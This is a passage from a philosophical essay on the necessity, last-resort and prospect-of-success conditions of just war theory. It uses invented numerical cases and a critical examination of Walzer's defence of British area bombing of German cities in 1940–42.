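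McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, leaves doing nothing out of the necessity test. He decides whether an act of defence is necessary by comparing it with other defences, negotiation and retreat, and whether it is proportionate by comparing it with submission. If killing someone is the only way to stop him from giving you a vicious pinch, the killing is necessary but disproportionate, and you have to put up with the pinch. Hurka must be leaving out doing nothing too, because the only alternatives he considers relevant are other ways of achieving the war's benefits. If doing nothing were among them, a war that did more harm than good would be worse than doing nothing and so could not be a last resort.

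The dispute is therefore mostly about whether submission belongs on the list of alternatives. Lazar includes it in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and that entry's *Notes to War* points out that if submission is the only alternative, last resort and proportionality become the same question. Everyone in the dispute would still require a government to compare its measure with doing nothing. But the choice of definition affects how much a leader claims by calling a measure necessary. In McMahan's sense, it may mean only that nothing else would have worked. "Military necessity" often claims even less because, as Lazar observes, people ordinarily use it to mean military advantage. It is safer to put doing nothing on the list, so that a measure must be tested against it as well as against the other alternatives.

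### Whether last resort means last in time

The name "last resort" suggests that a state must try everything else before it goes to war. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, distinguishes four readings of the requirement:

- The state must actually have tried every peaceful option.
- War must be necessary for achieving the just cause, so that no peaceful option could achieve it.
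- The state must have given every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success a reasonable time to work.
- War must be the least awful reasonable option, once the state has taken the harm done by the peaceful options into account.

Walzer rejected the literal demand to try everything before using force because "we can never reach lastness". A state can always hold another meeting or wait another month. Aloyo adds that the demand would oblige states to waste time on hopeless measures while people die. He thinks sanctions on Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria had little chance of ending its atrocities in the short or medium term, but the literal demand would have required other states to impose them before using force.

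Waiting can also make the eventual war worse. In Aloyo's example, several states impose sanctions that have a reasonable chance of success but fail. Meanwhile, the targeted leader sees that war may be coming and builds up his army. A war would then kill more people than an earlier one, and its chance of success might have fallen too low to justify fighting it. Hurka makes the same point about diplomacy.

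Aloyo also objects that peaceful measures are not always less harmful than force. Sanctions can kill innocent people, and a rule that always puts them ahead of force could require a state to choose the policy that kills more. Only the last of the four readings avoids this, and he thinks it repeats what proportionality already requires, so he would drop last resort. But the requirement seems worth keeping, because proportionality, as McMahan and many others use the term, compares a war only with doing nothing, and somebody still has to compare it with the other options. A separate requirement also gives critics a reason to ask for the list of alternatives, when a government might otherwise only assert that its war will do more good than harm.

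Last resort is better understood as last in order of preference. *Last Resort and Proportionality* defines it as the least evil means of resistance. Lazar's encyclopedia entry and his article both describe a trade-off between harm and the chance of success. If diplomacy would do less harm than war and is at least as likely to work, war is not a last resort. If diplomacy is less likely to work, whether war is a last resort depends on whether diplomacy would spare enough harm to justify the lower chance of success.

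The order of events still matters as evidence. A failed attempt at negotiation is good reason to think another will fail, and it often makes sense to start with measures that do little harm and are easy to reverse. But a government may go straight to a harsher measure if it has strong evidence that milder ones would fail or that trying them would do too much harm. It should be just as sceptical about force as about milder measures. Lazar warns that people almost always overestimate force's chance of success and overlook its unintended effects.

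### Applying the test

To apply the test, a decision-maker lists the options, estimates the harm each one could cause and the harm it would prevent, and compares the options in pairs. The list should include doing nothing, waiting, smaller versions of the proposed measure, and combinations of measures that would not be enough on their own.

The list should also cover what different parts of the government could do together. Lazar imagines three people who each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. He argues that people who act as a group must choose the strategy that is best for the group as a whole, and considers armies the clearest example of such a group. So a government cannot defend a bombing raid by saying that its air force had no alternative if its army or diplomats had one.

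It is less clear whether to include options that only someone else could carry out. *Necessity and Other-Defence* supposes that one person could stop an attack by inflicting five units of harm and another could stop it by inflicting three. If necessity compares only each person's own options, the first person may inflict five. The paper argues that he may not, because defensive harm is meant to prevent a wrong, and it doesn't matter who prevents it. But if he cannot know whether the other person will act, he may still be justified on his own evidence. A government may therefore have to rely on an ally's less harmful plan, but only if it has good reason to expect the ally to carry it out.

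An invented case shows how the comparisons work. A government expects an enemy army to massacre 1,000 people in a border city. It could slow the army by bombing a town on its supply route, which would kill civilians. It could also evacuate part of the city, bomb a railway bridge outside the town, or do both. Or it could negotiate for a week and then do both if the talks fail. The talks have a one-in-five chance of success, but if they fail, the partial evacuation and the bridge bombing will save 600 people instead of 700. The figures are expected deaths, with weights already applied.

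| Option | Harm risked | Harm averted | Extra harm from bombing the town | Extra harm averted by bombing the town | Does bombing the town pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 300 | 800 | Yes |
| Evacuate | 10 | 400 | 290 | 400 | Yes |
| Bomb the bridge | 60 | 500 | 240 | 300 | Yes |
| Evacuate and bomb the bridge | 70 | 700 | 230 | 100 | No |
| Negotiate first, then do both if talks fail | 56 | 680 | 244 | 120 | No |
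| Bomb the town | 300 | 800 | – | – | – |

An official who compared bombing the town only with doing nothing would conclude that it was necessary, because it would save 800 lives and take 300. Bombing the town also passes the test when compared with evacuation alone or with attacking the bridge alone, but it fails when compared with doing both or with negotiating first. Lazar's definition allows the government to choose evacuation alone, evacuation with the attack on the bridge, or negotiation followed by both. Hurka's definition requires it to evacuate and bomb the bridge immediately, because this option has the best balance of benefit over harm, though it is only six lives better than negotiating first.

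The weights can change the result as much as the forecasts can. If the townspeople's deaths deserve twice the weight they have in the table, bombing the town risks 600 units of harm. It still passes when compared with doing nothing, but fails when compared with evacuation alone. A government should therefore say openly how much weight it has given to the deaths of the people it proposes to kill. Even if a measure passed every comparison, deliberately attacking civilians would be justified only in a supreme emergency.

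Real decision-makers rarely have figures like these, and Lazar says that his own are only illustrations. McMahan offers a method that does not need numbers. The decision-maker starts with the least harmful option and asks whether the greater harm of the next option would be proportionate to the harm that the first would fail to prevent. Suppose a woman can kill an attacker and escape unhurt, or stop him harmlessly and suffer a painful bruise. Killing him would spare her only the bruise, which does not justify taking a life, so killing him is unnecessary. If the milder option would leave her with two broken legs, killing him might be proportionate and therefore necessary.

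When there are more than two options, McMahan suggests making the winner of each comparison the new default. He admits that this method has a serious weakness, because option A may be better than B, and B better than C, while C is better than A. This can happen when some considerations matter only in a direct comparison of A and C. A decision-maker who had already eliminated C would never discover the conflict. Comparing every pair is safer, and takes fifteen comparisons for the six options in the table, but it reveals such a conflict without settling it.

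Another mistake is to compare the harm of different options as if they all had the same chance of success. Under Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forces choosing between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must attack the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar imagines a commander who has to kill twenty elite enemy soldiers hiding in a block of flats with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill the soldiers, but also many of the civilians. Snipers would endanger no civilians, but a few of the soldiers would probably escape. If their escape makes the advantages dissimilar, a rule of this kind does not require the commander to use snipers, however many civilians the artillery would kill, as long as the harm is proportionate. Lazar would have him give up some military advantage to spare them. Critics of a measure can make the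 opposite mistake, by proposing a gentler alternative without admitting that it is less likely to work.

Governments also tend to dismiss options that nobody has tried. Evidence about an untried option is often thin, which justifies a wide range of estimates of its chance of success, but not an estimate of zero. Walzer objected to Hiroshima partly because the Americans had never made Japan a serious offer, so he argued that they could not count negotiation as a failure. Even when an option has been tried and failed, a different version may work, since an enemy who refuses one set of terms may accept another. If the danger leaves enough time, a limited trial is often the easiest way to find out whether an option works.

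## Testing whether the measure is likely to work

To meet the prospect-of-success condition, a government needs evidence for its estimate of how likely a harsh measure is to work. Ruling out every gentler option does not provide this evidence. Lazar's comparisons don't either, since he takes the odds as given, as with the 0.9 and 0.5 chances of survival.

### What has to be likely

According to McInerney's *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, most just war theorists take success to mean averting or mitigating an imminent threat. For an overriding measure, that threat is the danger the government cites, so carrying out the measure is not enough. Suppose an air force is 90 per cent sure that it can destroy a town's railway yard. Losing the yard has a 30 per cent chance of cutting off an enemy army's supplies, and losing the supplies has a 20 per cent chance of stopping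 the army from committing an imminent massacre. The raid then has only about a 5 per cent chance of preventing the massacre. If an officer tells a minister that the raid will probably succeed, meaning that it will destroy the yard, the minister may wrongly conclude that it will probably prevent the massacre.

The danger might also have passed without the measure, so the measure should be judged by how much it raises the chance of averting the danger. In two invented cases, a militia holds 1,000 villagers and will kill them all unless a rescue succeeds. The government could improve the rescue's odds by bombing a nearby town, which would kill 50 civilians.

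| Case | Chance of rescue with the bombing | Chance of rescue without it | Difference | Villagers saved by the bombing, on average | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 20 | 50 |
| Second village | 10% | 0% | 10 points | 100 | 50 |

In the first case, the villagers will probably live whether or not the government bombs the town, perhaps because talks are going well. The government can therefore truthfully say that they will probably live if it bombs, even though on average the bombing kills more people than it saves. In the second case, the bombing will probably fail, yet it does five times as much good. That may still not justify it, since the civilians have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed.

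In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer presents the British case for bombing cities in terms of how much the bombing would change the chance of defeating Germany. He asks the reader to suppose that without the bombing, the probability of Germany's eventual defeat would be "radically reduced". He adds that the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the more justifiable the bombing was. This is true only if the bombing would have helped. If Germany had a 95 per cent chance of winning without it and a 94 per cent chance with it, Britain was in desperate trouble, but the bombing barely improved its prospects.

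Winning does not prove that the measure worked. Walzer admits that a leader who gambles on such a measure and wins may still have been wrong, because the victory may not have required the crime. Judging the leader fairly means reconstructing two forecasts, with and without the measure, from the evidence available at the time.

### Rival accounts of the condition

Many writers treat a reasonable chance of success as a separate threshold, so that a war with worse odds is wrong whatever else can be said for it. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low". Buzar (2024), in *Do the Weak Have a Right to Fight the Strong?*, describes a stricter version by Frances Harbour, who prefers the term "reasonable probability" because some hope or chance of success nearly always exists. In 1588 an unexpected storm greatly reduced the Spanish Armada's chances against England,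 but the British could not sensibly have counted on another storm if Germany had invaded in 1940. Harbour wants an estimate based on evidence, not on how people feel about the cause.

Her demand for evidence is worth keeping on any account of the condition, but her threshold gives the wrong result for the two villages. A threshold of 50 per cent would allow the bombing that saves 20 people and forbid the one that saves 100. Lowering it to 5 per cent would allow both. No threshold for the chance of rescue could allow only the second bombing, because its chance is 10 per cent and the first's is 60. A threshold for how much the measure raises the chance of success would do better, but it would still treat a small improvement in a nation's chance of survival like an equally small improvement in the chance of saving a bridge.

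Hurka thinks the prospect-of-success condition is part of proportionality rather than a separate threshold, because a war with little chance of achieving anything does harm out of proportion to its expected benefits. A war with a 1 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people saves 1,000 on average, and that figure should be weighed against the number of people it will kill. This approach gives the right answer in the case of the two villages, provided that the benefits are measured from the baseline.

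The philosopher Daniel Statman defined the success condition in *On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense* (2008), which Hereth quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors* (2022). Statman says the condition is meant to prevent people from dying in vain. He distinguishes an objective version, which requires that the defence actually succeed, from a subjective one, which requires only a reasonable belief that it will. The subjective version fits an evidence-relative standard. Statman also links the condition to necessity, arguing in a passage quoted by Steinhoff that before something can be a last resort "it must first be a resort". On this view, pointless harm is wrong even if it is slight and the person who suffers it is guilty.

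In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, Suzanne Uniacke (2014) holds that a state needs a reasonable prospect of success before it goes to war, but that a person may fight off an attacker even against poor odds. She traces the difference to assumptions about political authority. Lang's argument helps to explain why authority matters. He considers the objection that the condition favours bullies, because resistance is harder to justify the stronger the aggressor is. He replies that soldiers fight under orders and civilians die as well, so a government that fights a hopeless war wastes lives that are not its own. This reasoning applies even more strongly to overriding measures, because the enemy civilians who die never accepted the government's authority.

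In later work Uniacke argues that conditions meant to guide action should not merge morally distinct elements. McInerney also denies that proportionality can absorb the success condition. Hurka seems right about the logic, since the chance of success matters because of the good it makes likely. But in practice, merging the two conditions lets a leader report only the expected benefit and hide a very poor chance of success behind a very large stake. It is safer to report the chance and the stake separately and then multiply them.

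Buzar would suspend the condition when a state fights a defensive war for its survival. He thinks it did apply to Melos, a small island state that Athens ordered to submit in 416 BC. The Melians refused, trusting in the gods and in Spartan help, and were destroyed. In Buzar's view, they would have lost some independence by submitting, but their state would have survived, so their leaders should have considered the odds. Ukraine's survival, by contrast, was at stake in February 2022. Experts expected Kyiv to fall within the week, as Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?* notes, but Buzar holds that Ukraine would have had the right to fight even if they had been correct.

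Buzar is writing about the decision to go to war. If his exemption also covered killing civilians, it would cancel the success condition in every supreme emergency, since a supreme emergency always threatens a people's survival. Ukraine shows how wrong a confident forecast can be, which supports the claim in *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security* that estimating the results of a war is "fiendishly difficult". But this difficulty is also a reason against overriding measures, because a government that cannot tell how a war will go can hardly be sure that killing civilians will change the result.

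### Hopeless resistance

In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. Yitzhak Zuckerman, one of their leaders, said in 1968 that fewer than a thousand people had fought a mighty army and that nobody doubted the outcome, according to testimony published by Echoes & Reflections (2017). Marek Edelman, another fighter, described the uprising as a struggle to choose how to die, as POLIN Museum's *April 19, 1943* recounts.

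The rising was perhaps not quite hopeless. In an appeal included in a Yad Vashem collection of documents, the ghetto underground told people that "he who fights for his life has a chance to save himself". An appeal for recruits is weak evidence of what its writers expected, but Zuckerman did survive and later gave his interview. Still, the fighters had almost no chance of stopping the deportations or saving most of the people in the ghetto. If killing in self-defence requires a reasonable chance of averting the threat, they were wrong to kill the Germans who had come for them. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, and Statman treats it as a reason to doubt any theory that implies it.

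He tries to keep the condition by changing what counts as success. Even though the fighters could not save their lives, they could defend their honour. He argues that an aggressor who treats people as objects degrades them, and that private thoughts of one's own worth are not an adequate answer. Concrete resistance shows the aggressor, the victims and any onlookers that the victims are not objects. Since resisting itself reaffirms their honour, it almost always achieves its aim and so satisfies the success condition.

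In *Necessity and Liability* (2016), Joseph Bowen objects that Statman has to explain why affirming one's honour requires hurting anyone. If a harmless gesture would do as well, violence fails the necessity condition. Hereth turns this into a dilemma. If people who do not fight back keep their honour, violence is not necessary to protect it. If they lose it, then the Jews who went to Treblinka without fighting, and rape victims who do not resist, are left without honour, which Hereth rightly finds repugnant. Statman could reply that resistance restores something the aggressor has attacked, without implying that other victims have failed, but he would still need to show that nothing gentler could restore it. Also, if resisting almost always counts as success, the success condition hardly ever rules anything out, so it is of little use as a limit.

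Other writers defend hopeless resistance without appealing to honour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Edmund Flanigan's 2023 proposal that such resistance is a fitting protest against a wrong, and William Bell's 2026 proposal that it gives aggressors what they deserve. In *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, Husak (2018) imagines a victim who can do nothing to her killer except scratch his arm. He thinks almost everyone would allow the scratch. Resistance that averts no harm can still have a point, and Husak looks for one. He also warns that intuitions about such cases may be unreliable, because real victims are never certain that resistance is useless. He asks whether anyone would tell the victim not to scratch if she thought there was even a 1 per cent chance of preventing some later harm.

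Steinhoff denies that resisting an attacker requires any chance of success. In his example, a man is forcing a knife towards Sally's chest and has decided that it will enter exactly twenty seconds after he threw her down. However hard she pushes back, he pushes just hard enough to keep to his schedule. Her resistance changes nothing, but it would be very odd to say that she is not defending herself or that she ought to let go of his wrist.

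McInerney argues that a doomed defence can bring benefits beyond the immediate fight, protecting people by wearing down the aggressor's army or by showing other states that aggression harms the aggressor. In August 1914 Germany demanded passage for its army through Belgium. The Belgian chief of staff said his army could not halt the Germans, but Belgium fought anyway. By McInerney's account, the resistance delayed the Germans by two days, and there were 5,000 civilian casualties that August alone. His argument depends on real effects, so it needs evidence, and Belgium is not an encouraging example because Germany invaded it again in 1940.

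### Why the innocent are different

All these defences of hopeless resistance depend on who suffers the harm. Striking an attacker may vindicate a victim's honour, protest against the attack or give the attacker what he deserves. If a ghetto fighter had bombed a crowded tram in Berlin, with no prospect of saving anyone in Warsaw, killing the passengers would have done none of these things.

Theorists dispute whether an attacker's liability covers pointless harm. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Helen Frowe, a poisoner has already given his victim a fatal dose for which there is no antidote. Some hold that he is not liable to harm, since hurting him cannot save her, while others say his own conduct makes him liable anyway. A bystander's position is much clearer. She is not liable, so harming her needs a lesser-evil justification, and a measure with no chance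 of success has none because it would achieve no greater good.

Steinhoff, who is unusually harsh on aggressors, makes a similar distinction. He thinks the necessity requirement exists to protect innocent people from careless defenders and does not rest on the aggressor's rights. So even a writer who rejects the success condition for resistance to attackers gives no support to hopeless attacks on civilians. People may choose to die fighting, and their despair may excuse much of what they do to their killers, but it does not entitle them to kill people who are not attacking them.

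### Tiny chances and immeasurable evils

Supreme emergencies raise the opposite problem, because the evil is enormous and the measure has some chance, perhaps a very small one, of averting it. Walzer called the consequences of a final Nazi victory "literally beyond calculation" and described the decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a "determinate crime", the killing of innocent people, against an "immeasurable evil". If the evil really is immeasurable, it is hard to see why a one-in-a-million chance of averting it would not be enough.

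Walzer declined to put numbers on the wager. He did not know what the probabilities were or how anyone might calculate them, and he was not sure that different figures would affect the moral argument unless they were very different. He also distrusted this kind of accounting, and to make it look absurd he invented the figure of 278,966 civilians killed to save an unknown but probably larger number of people. He asked leaders to study the case closely, take the best advice, look for alternatives, and make sure that their sense of danger was neither hysterical nor self-serving. He thought that leaders who had done all this had to wager.

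These requirements test how carefully leaders have thought, but they do not set a minimum chance of success. A leader could meet them after learning from excellent advisers that the odds are a million to one. Walzer's example is less alarming, because he assumes that giving up the bombing would greatly reduce the chance of defeating Germany. People who apply his language of immeasurable evil to small differences in the odds go well beyond his argument, which was about a large one.

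Some arithmetic shows how the stake takes over. Suppose a measure would kill 100,000 civilians, and count every death equally for the moment.

| Deaths in the disaster | Reduction in its probability at which the measure breaks even |
|---|---|
| 50 million | 1 in 500 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| Infinitely bad | Any reduction at all |

Giving the civilians' deaths ten times as much weight raises the first figure to 1 in 50 and the second to 1 in 5,000, but it makes no difference to the last row. Any positive chance multiplied by an infinite stake is infinite, so the measure passes however much harm it does and however unlikely it is to help. Almost any atrocity has some conceivable chance of helping, if only because it might distract the enemy at the right moment, so the success condition excludes almost nothing. The calculation also can't distinguish good plans from bad ones, since a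 90 per cent chance and a one-in-a-billion chance both have infinite expected value.

One reply is that "immeasurable" may mean only that nobody can put a figure on the evil, not that the evil is infinite. A Nazi empire that lasted a thousand years would have been worse than one that lasted ten, which makes no sense if both were infinitely bad. This is a good reason to reject infinite stakes, but finite stakes can still be large enough to justify terrible acts that have only a tiny chance of success.

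Another reply is to ignore any chance below some cut-off, such as one in a million. People do this in everyday life, often sensibly. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and many risks just below it can add up to a serious one.

### The net test

A better answer is to count the dangers that the measure creates. So far the calculation has assumed that the measure would cause 100,000 deaths and nothing worse, but drastic measures can often cause something worse. Attacking an enemy's cities might bring a powerful neutral state into the war on the enemy's side, or use up aircraft that the army needs to stop an invasion. Dropping a safety constraint to win an AI race might itself lead to loss of control. If a measure can bring about an evil as large as the one it is meant to prevent, the size of the evil no longer decides the comparison, because it counts on both sides.

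Suppose a measure lowers the probability of the original disaster by *a* but adds a probability *b* of a new disaster. If both disasters have the same size *V*, and the measure is also sure to do harm *H*, its expected benefit is (*a* − *b*) × *V* − *H*. When *V* is huge, whether this benefit is positive depends almost entirely on whether *a* is greater than *b*. The same holds if *V* is infinite, provided that one subtracts the probabilities first, since multiplying first gives infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

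This net test requires the measure to remove more danger than it adds. In the invented cases below, the original disaster has a 20 per cent chance of happening without the measure. The disaster the measure might cause would be equally bad, and the two cannot both happen.

| Measure | Chance of the original disaster | Chance of the new disaster | Total danger | Danger removed | Danger added | Does it pass? |
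|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 20% | – | – | – |
| A | 15% | 0% | 15% | 5 points | 0 points | Yes |
| B | 15% | 3% | 18% | 5 points | 3 points | Yes |
| C | 15% | 8% | 23% | 5 points | 8 points | No |
| D | 5% | 16% | 21% | 15 points | 16 points | No |

Measure D is the best of the four at preventing the original disaster, so a government that looked only at that disaster would choose it. But it leaves people slightly worse off than doing nothing. Governments can easily make this mistake because the officials who propose a measure have usually spent months studying the danger it is meant to remove and far less time studying any danger it might create.

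If the two disasters differ in size, we have to multiply each probability by the size of its disaster. A measure that removes a 5 per cent chance of losing ten million lives, but adds a 1 per cent chance of losing a hundred million, prevents 500,000 deaths on average and causes a million.

The net test also deals with many of the tiny chances. It is usually as easy to imagine a remote way in which an atrocity might destroy the world as one in which it might save it. Without evidence that saving the world is the more likely result, a government has no reason to think that *a* is greater than *b*. Raising the stakes does not change this, because it increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally. Harbour's insistence on evidence matters most here, because a difference of one in a million is worth acting on only if forecasters can tell which outcome is more likely, and forecasts of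 war are rarely accurate to within several percentage points.

Some hard cases remain, such as a measure that good evidence shows would reduce the danger by one in ten thousand and add no comparable danger of its own. If the stakes are high enough, the expected benefit would still outweigh the deaths of a great many innocent people. Someone who believes in rights can refuse such a measure more easily than a strict consequentialist can, on the ground that an innocent person does not lose her claim to live because her death would slightly improve the odds for others. Walzer does not settle the matter, but his own case for bombing rests on a radical difference in the odds, so it gives little support to anyone relying on a slight one.

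A measure must pass the net test, but passing does not by itself justify it. The measure may reduce the total danger and still be unnecessary because a gentler one would reduce it as much. When the stakes are more ordinary, its certain harm *H* also counts heavily again. The total must include danger to everyone. Otherwise a government could pass the test by making its own people safer while exposing a neighbouring country to an equal or greater risk. Walzer points out that the line between combatants and noncombatants does not separate Allied civilians from enemy ones, and the same reasoning applies to foreigners in the total.

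## The British bombing of German cities, 1940 to mid-1942

Walzer argues that British leaders could justify bombing German cities for about two years, from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Over that period Bomber Command, the bomber force of the Royal Air Force (RAF), moved from attacking factories and railways to area bombing, aiming at built-up districts rather than particular military targets. The change was slower and less steady than Walzer's account suggests. The dates matter because a measure has to be necessary and likely enough to work when leaders adopt it, and both the danger and the evidence changed from month to month.

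### From oil plants to city centres

British bombers began their campaign against Germany on the night of 15 May 1940, when 99 aircraft set out for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, the main industrial region. On 4 June, the last day of the Dunkirk evacuation, the Air Staff warned Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, not to let night bombing "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action". The official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), traces how the Air Staff gave up this rule within five months.

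Poor aim was a large part of the reason for choosing targets in towns. In July the Air Staff gave Portal ten aircraft factories and depots to destroy, and he replied that average crews could reliably find only three, even by moonlight. Most of the ten stood in thinly populated country, where the many bombs that missed would hit nothing of importance, while bombs that missed a target in a town could still do damage. On 11 September, after the German air force had begun its heavy raids on London, Portal proposed answering each indiscriminate German raid with an indiscriminate raid on one of twenty German towns. Richard Peirse, the Vice-Chief of the Air Staff, still wanted specific targets and accepted civilian deaths only as a by-product. In October Portal became Chief of the Air Staff, and Peirse took over Bomber Command.

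On 30 October 1940 the Air Staff gave Peirse two main aims, oil and German morale. When conditions were wrong for attacking oil plants, his crews were to raid Berlin and other towns, start fires, and bomb the fires so that firemen could not put them out. Webster and Frankland identify this as the technique that became known as area bombing. Walzer dates the change to November, after the German raid on Coventry. That raid took place two weeks after the directive, so it may have hardened British attitudes but can't have caused the policy. According to Harmon's *Are We Beasts?* (1991), the first area attack on a German population centre followed in December, against Mannheim.

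In January 1941 the Air Staff partly reversed itself, making seventeen synthetic oil plants the sole primary target and keeping towns as the alternative for nights when crews could not attack oil. By 8 July 1941 the RAF had dropped about 31,000 tons of bombs on German targets, and Harmon reports that crews had aimed some 7,000 tons at population centres. Attacks on cities were therefore a minority of the British bombing effort in the first of Walzer's two years.

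The oil plan assumed that crews could find an oil plant. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant assisting Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, compared 633 photographs taken on night raids in June and July with the crews' claims. The resulting Butt Report covered aircraft whose crews said they had attacked their target.

| Where or when | Share of attacking aircraft that came within five miles of the target |
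|---|---|
| All raids | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr | One in ten |
| Full moon | Two in five |
| New moon | One in fifteen |

Many crews set out but never attacked. About one in five of all the aircraft that took off came within five miles of the target, and a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles.

The British could now stop bombing Germany at night, wait for better navigation, or choose targets large enough to hit. On 14 February 1942 the Air Staff made the morale of German civilians, and of industrial workers in particular, Bomber Command's primary objective. Crews were to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris, who strongly supported the policy, took over Bomber Command that month.

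Cherwell sent Churchill a numerical argument in a minute on 30 March. He reckoned that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless, and that an average bomber would drop about 40 tons in its working life. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on the 58 largest German towns, the 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Those towns had about 22 million inhabitants, roughly a third of the German population. Cherwell saw "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

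Other government scientists disputed Cherwell's estimate of how many houses the bombing would destroy. Henry Tizard thought it was five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought six. By Tizard's figure, the same bombers would make between 4 and 8 million people homeless, well short of a third of Germany's population. Walzer suspects that some of the scientists also had moral objections, but he knows of no occasion when they stated them.

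### Walzer's wager and what it asks

After Dunkirk, Britain had no army on the continent, and its navy could not reach the interior of Germany. Harris later wrote that Bomber Command was the only force in the West that could hurt the enemy at home. Churchill had reasoned the same way in a minute of July 1940, writing that the only sure path to victory was an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. Meanwhile, the German armies kept winning, and a Nazi victory seemed both close and unbearable.

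Walzer then supposes that the bombing made a radical difference to the chance of defeating Germany, an exercise he calls "a common and a morally important fantasy". Even then, a leader must not wager on bombing if there is a reasonable chance of avoiding a Nazi victory in another way. Walzer also requires careful study, good advice and a sense of danger that is neither hysterical nor self-serving.

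British leaders weighed their choice of targets well and without panic. In January 1941 the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three armed services, compared oil, transport, power stations, shipyards and morale as targets, and set out the arguments for and against each. Their study of the bombing's effects was much weaker. In October 1940 Peirse privately warned the Air Staff that only one in five of his aircraft found the target on longer flights, and one in three on shorter ones. Two months later Portal worked out the oil plan assuming that half the aircraft would find the target. Nobody systematically checked the crews' claims against photographs until Butt did, ten months after the Air Staff first ordered attacks on morale.

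The leaders also seem to have been self-serving. The RAF owed its existence as a separate service largely to the idea of bombing Germany, and the officers who advised the government had built their careers on that idea. Walzer himself remarks that Harris sometimes sounds in his memoirs like a bureaucrat defending his office. Revenge was another motive. In July 1941 Churchill told Londoners that they would vote overwhelmingly to repay the Germans in full measure and more. A poll that year found that about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed rural areas of northern England wanted reprisals, compared with 45 per cent in central London. A measure can still be necessary when its advocates have mixed motives, but those motives are a reason to examine their advice more closely.

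### The alternatives

The most urgent danger in the summer of 1940 was an invasion, and bombing cities did little to prevent one. Germany could not safely land an army without controlling the air over southern England, and RAF fighters denied it that control. British bombers helped by attacking a plainly military target, the barges the Germans were gathering in the Channel ports. Bellamy is right that the German air force's failure over Britain, not the destruction of German cities, ended this part of the emergency.

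The British government turned to bombing cities once it felt safer from invasion, which fits poorly with Walzer's argument. When invasion seemed closest, British policy was still to aim at specific military and industrial targets. On 30 September the Air Ministry told Bomber Command that the immediate threat of invasion had receded. A month later, in a draft of the October directive, the Air Staff gave the reduced threat as a reason why the time was "particularly opportune" for an attack on German morale.

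Walzer could answer that Britain faced dangers other than invasion. Harmon stresses that Britain depended on imported food and that German submarines might have starved it into defeat without a landing. Even if Britain held out, Germany might have kept control of the rest of Europe. The Chiefs of Staff thought bombers could do little against the submarines' bases and shipyards, because the ports were heavily defended and the construction yards were small and scattered. Convoy escorts and sea patrols, however, dealt with the submarine threat directly and did not require aircraft to find shipyards in the dark. They needed long-range aircraft that Bomber Command also wanted.

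Bellamy proposes tactical support as another alternative. In lectures to army officers between 1931 and 1934, the RAF officer John Slessor had argued that aircraft are most useful for cutting an enemy army's supplies and communications and supporting troops on the ground. This was sound advice for the battle of France, and the Allies used the method to great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944. In the winter of 1940–41, however, Britain had no army in western Europe to support. It was fighting in Africa, and Harris later had to resist repeated calls to send elsewhere the aircraft he wanted to use against Germany. Tactical support could have helped Britain's armies avoid defeat, but it offered no quick way to weaken Germany itself.

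British bombing was so inaccurate that Bellamy's other alternative, heavier attacks on military targets with less care for the civilians nearby, might have killed many of the same people. When nine out of ten attacking crews in the Ruhr were more than five miles from the target, a commander could hardly call the deaths a side effect of destroying a factory. Walzer observes that the factory's survival was the really "unintended but foreseeable" result. Such raids might also have failed the proportionality test because they would have had so little military value. The case for them was stronger at the French ports, where crews found their targets more often and the Germans based submarines and invasion craft.

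The remaining alternative was to wait. Walzer concedes that Britain could have postponed its offensive until a better time, that the ordinary rules of war required it to, and that many in the armed forces wanted it to. In the autumn of 1940, waiting meant hoping for allies whom nobody could count on, but Britain could meanwhile defend itself, protect its shipping, attack the ports, train an army and improve its navigation. Area bombing would kill tens of thousands more civilians than waiting while taking these measures, so to be necessary it had to reduce the danger by much more.

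The comparison had changed again by February 1942, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and the United States had entered the war in December. Walzer dates the end of the emergency to the summer of 1942, when Churchill acknowledged that these allies had opened other possibilities, but both were already fighting in February, when the Air Staff made civilian morale the primary target. A defender of the directive can fairly reply that nobody knew then whether the Soviet Union would survive the year, and that American armies were a long way from Europe. Still, Walzer's standard is a reasonable chance of another way, and an alliance with the two largest industrial powers outside Germany's control surely offered one.

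Harmon, who defends the early bombing as a "tragic necessity", argues that it was also meant to keep the Soviet Union in the war. Britain feared that the Soviet Union would make a separate peace, as Russia had in 1918, and bombing Germany was one of the few ways to show that Britain was fighting too. On 7 July 1941 Churchill promised Stalin that air attacks would relieve some of the strain on him, and told Portal the same day to devastate German cities so that German aircraft would have to return from the East. This is a better argument than the hope of winning by bombing alone, because the bombers had to achieve much less. But raids on German oil plants and railways would also have kept fighters and guns in Germany, even if most of the bombs missed. To show that area bombing was necessary, Harmon would need evidence that killing civilians kept the Soviet Union in the war when other raids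 and supplies would not have.

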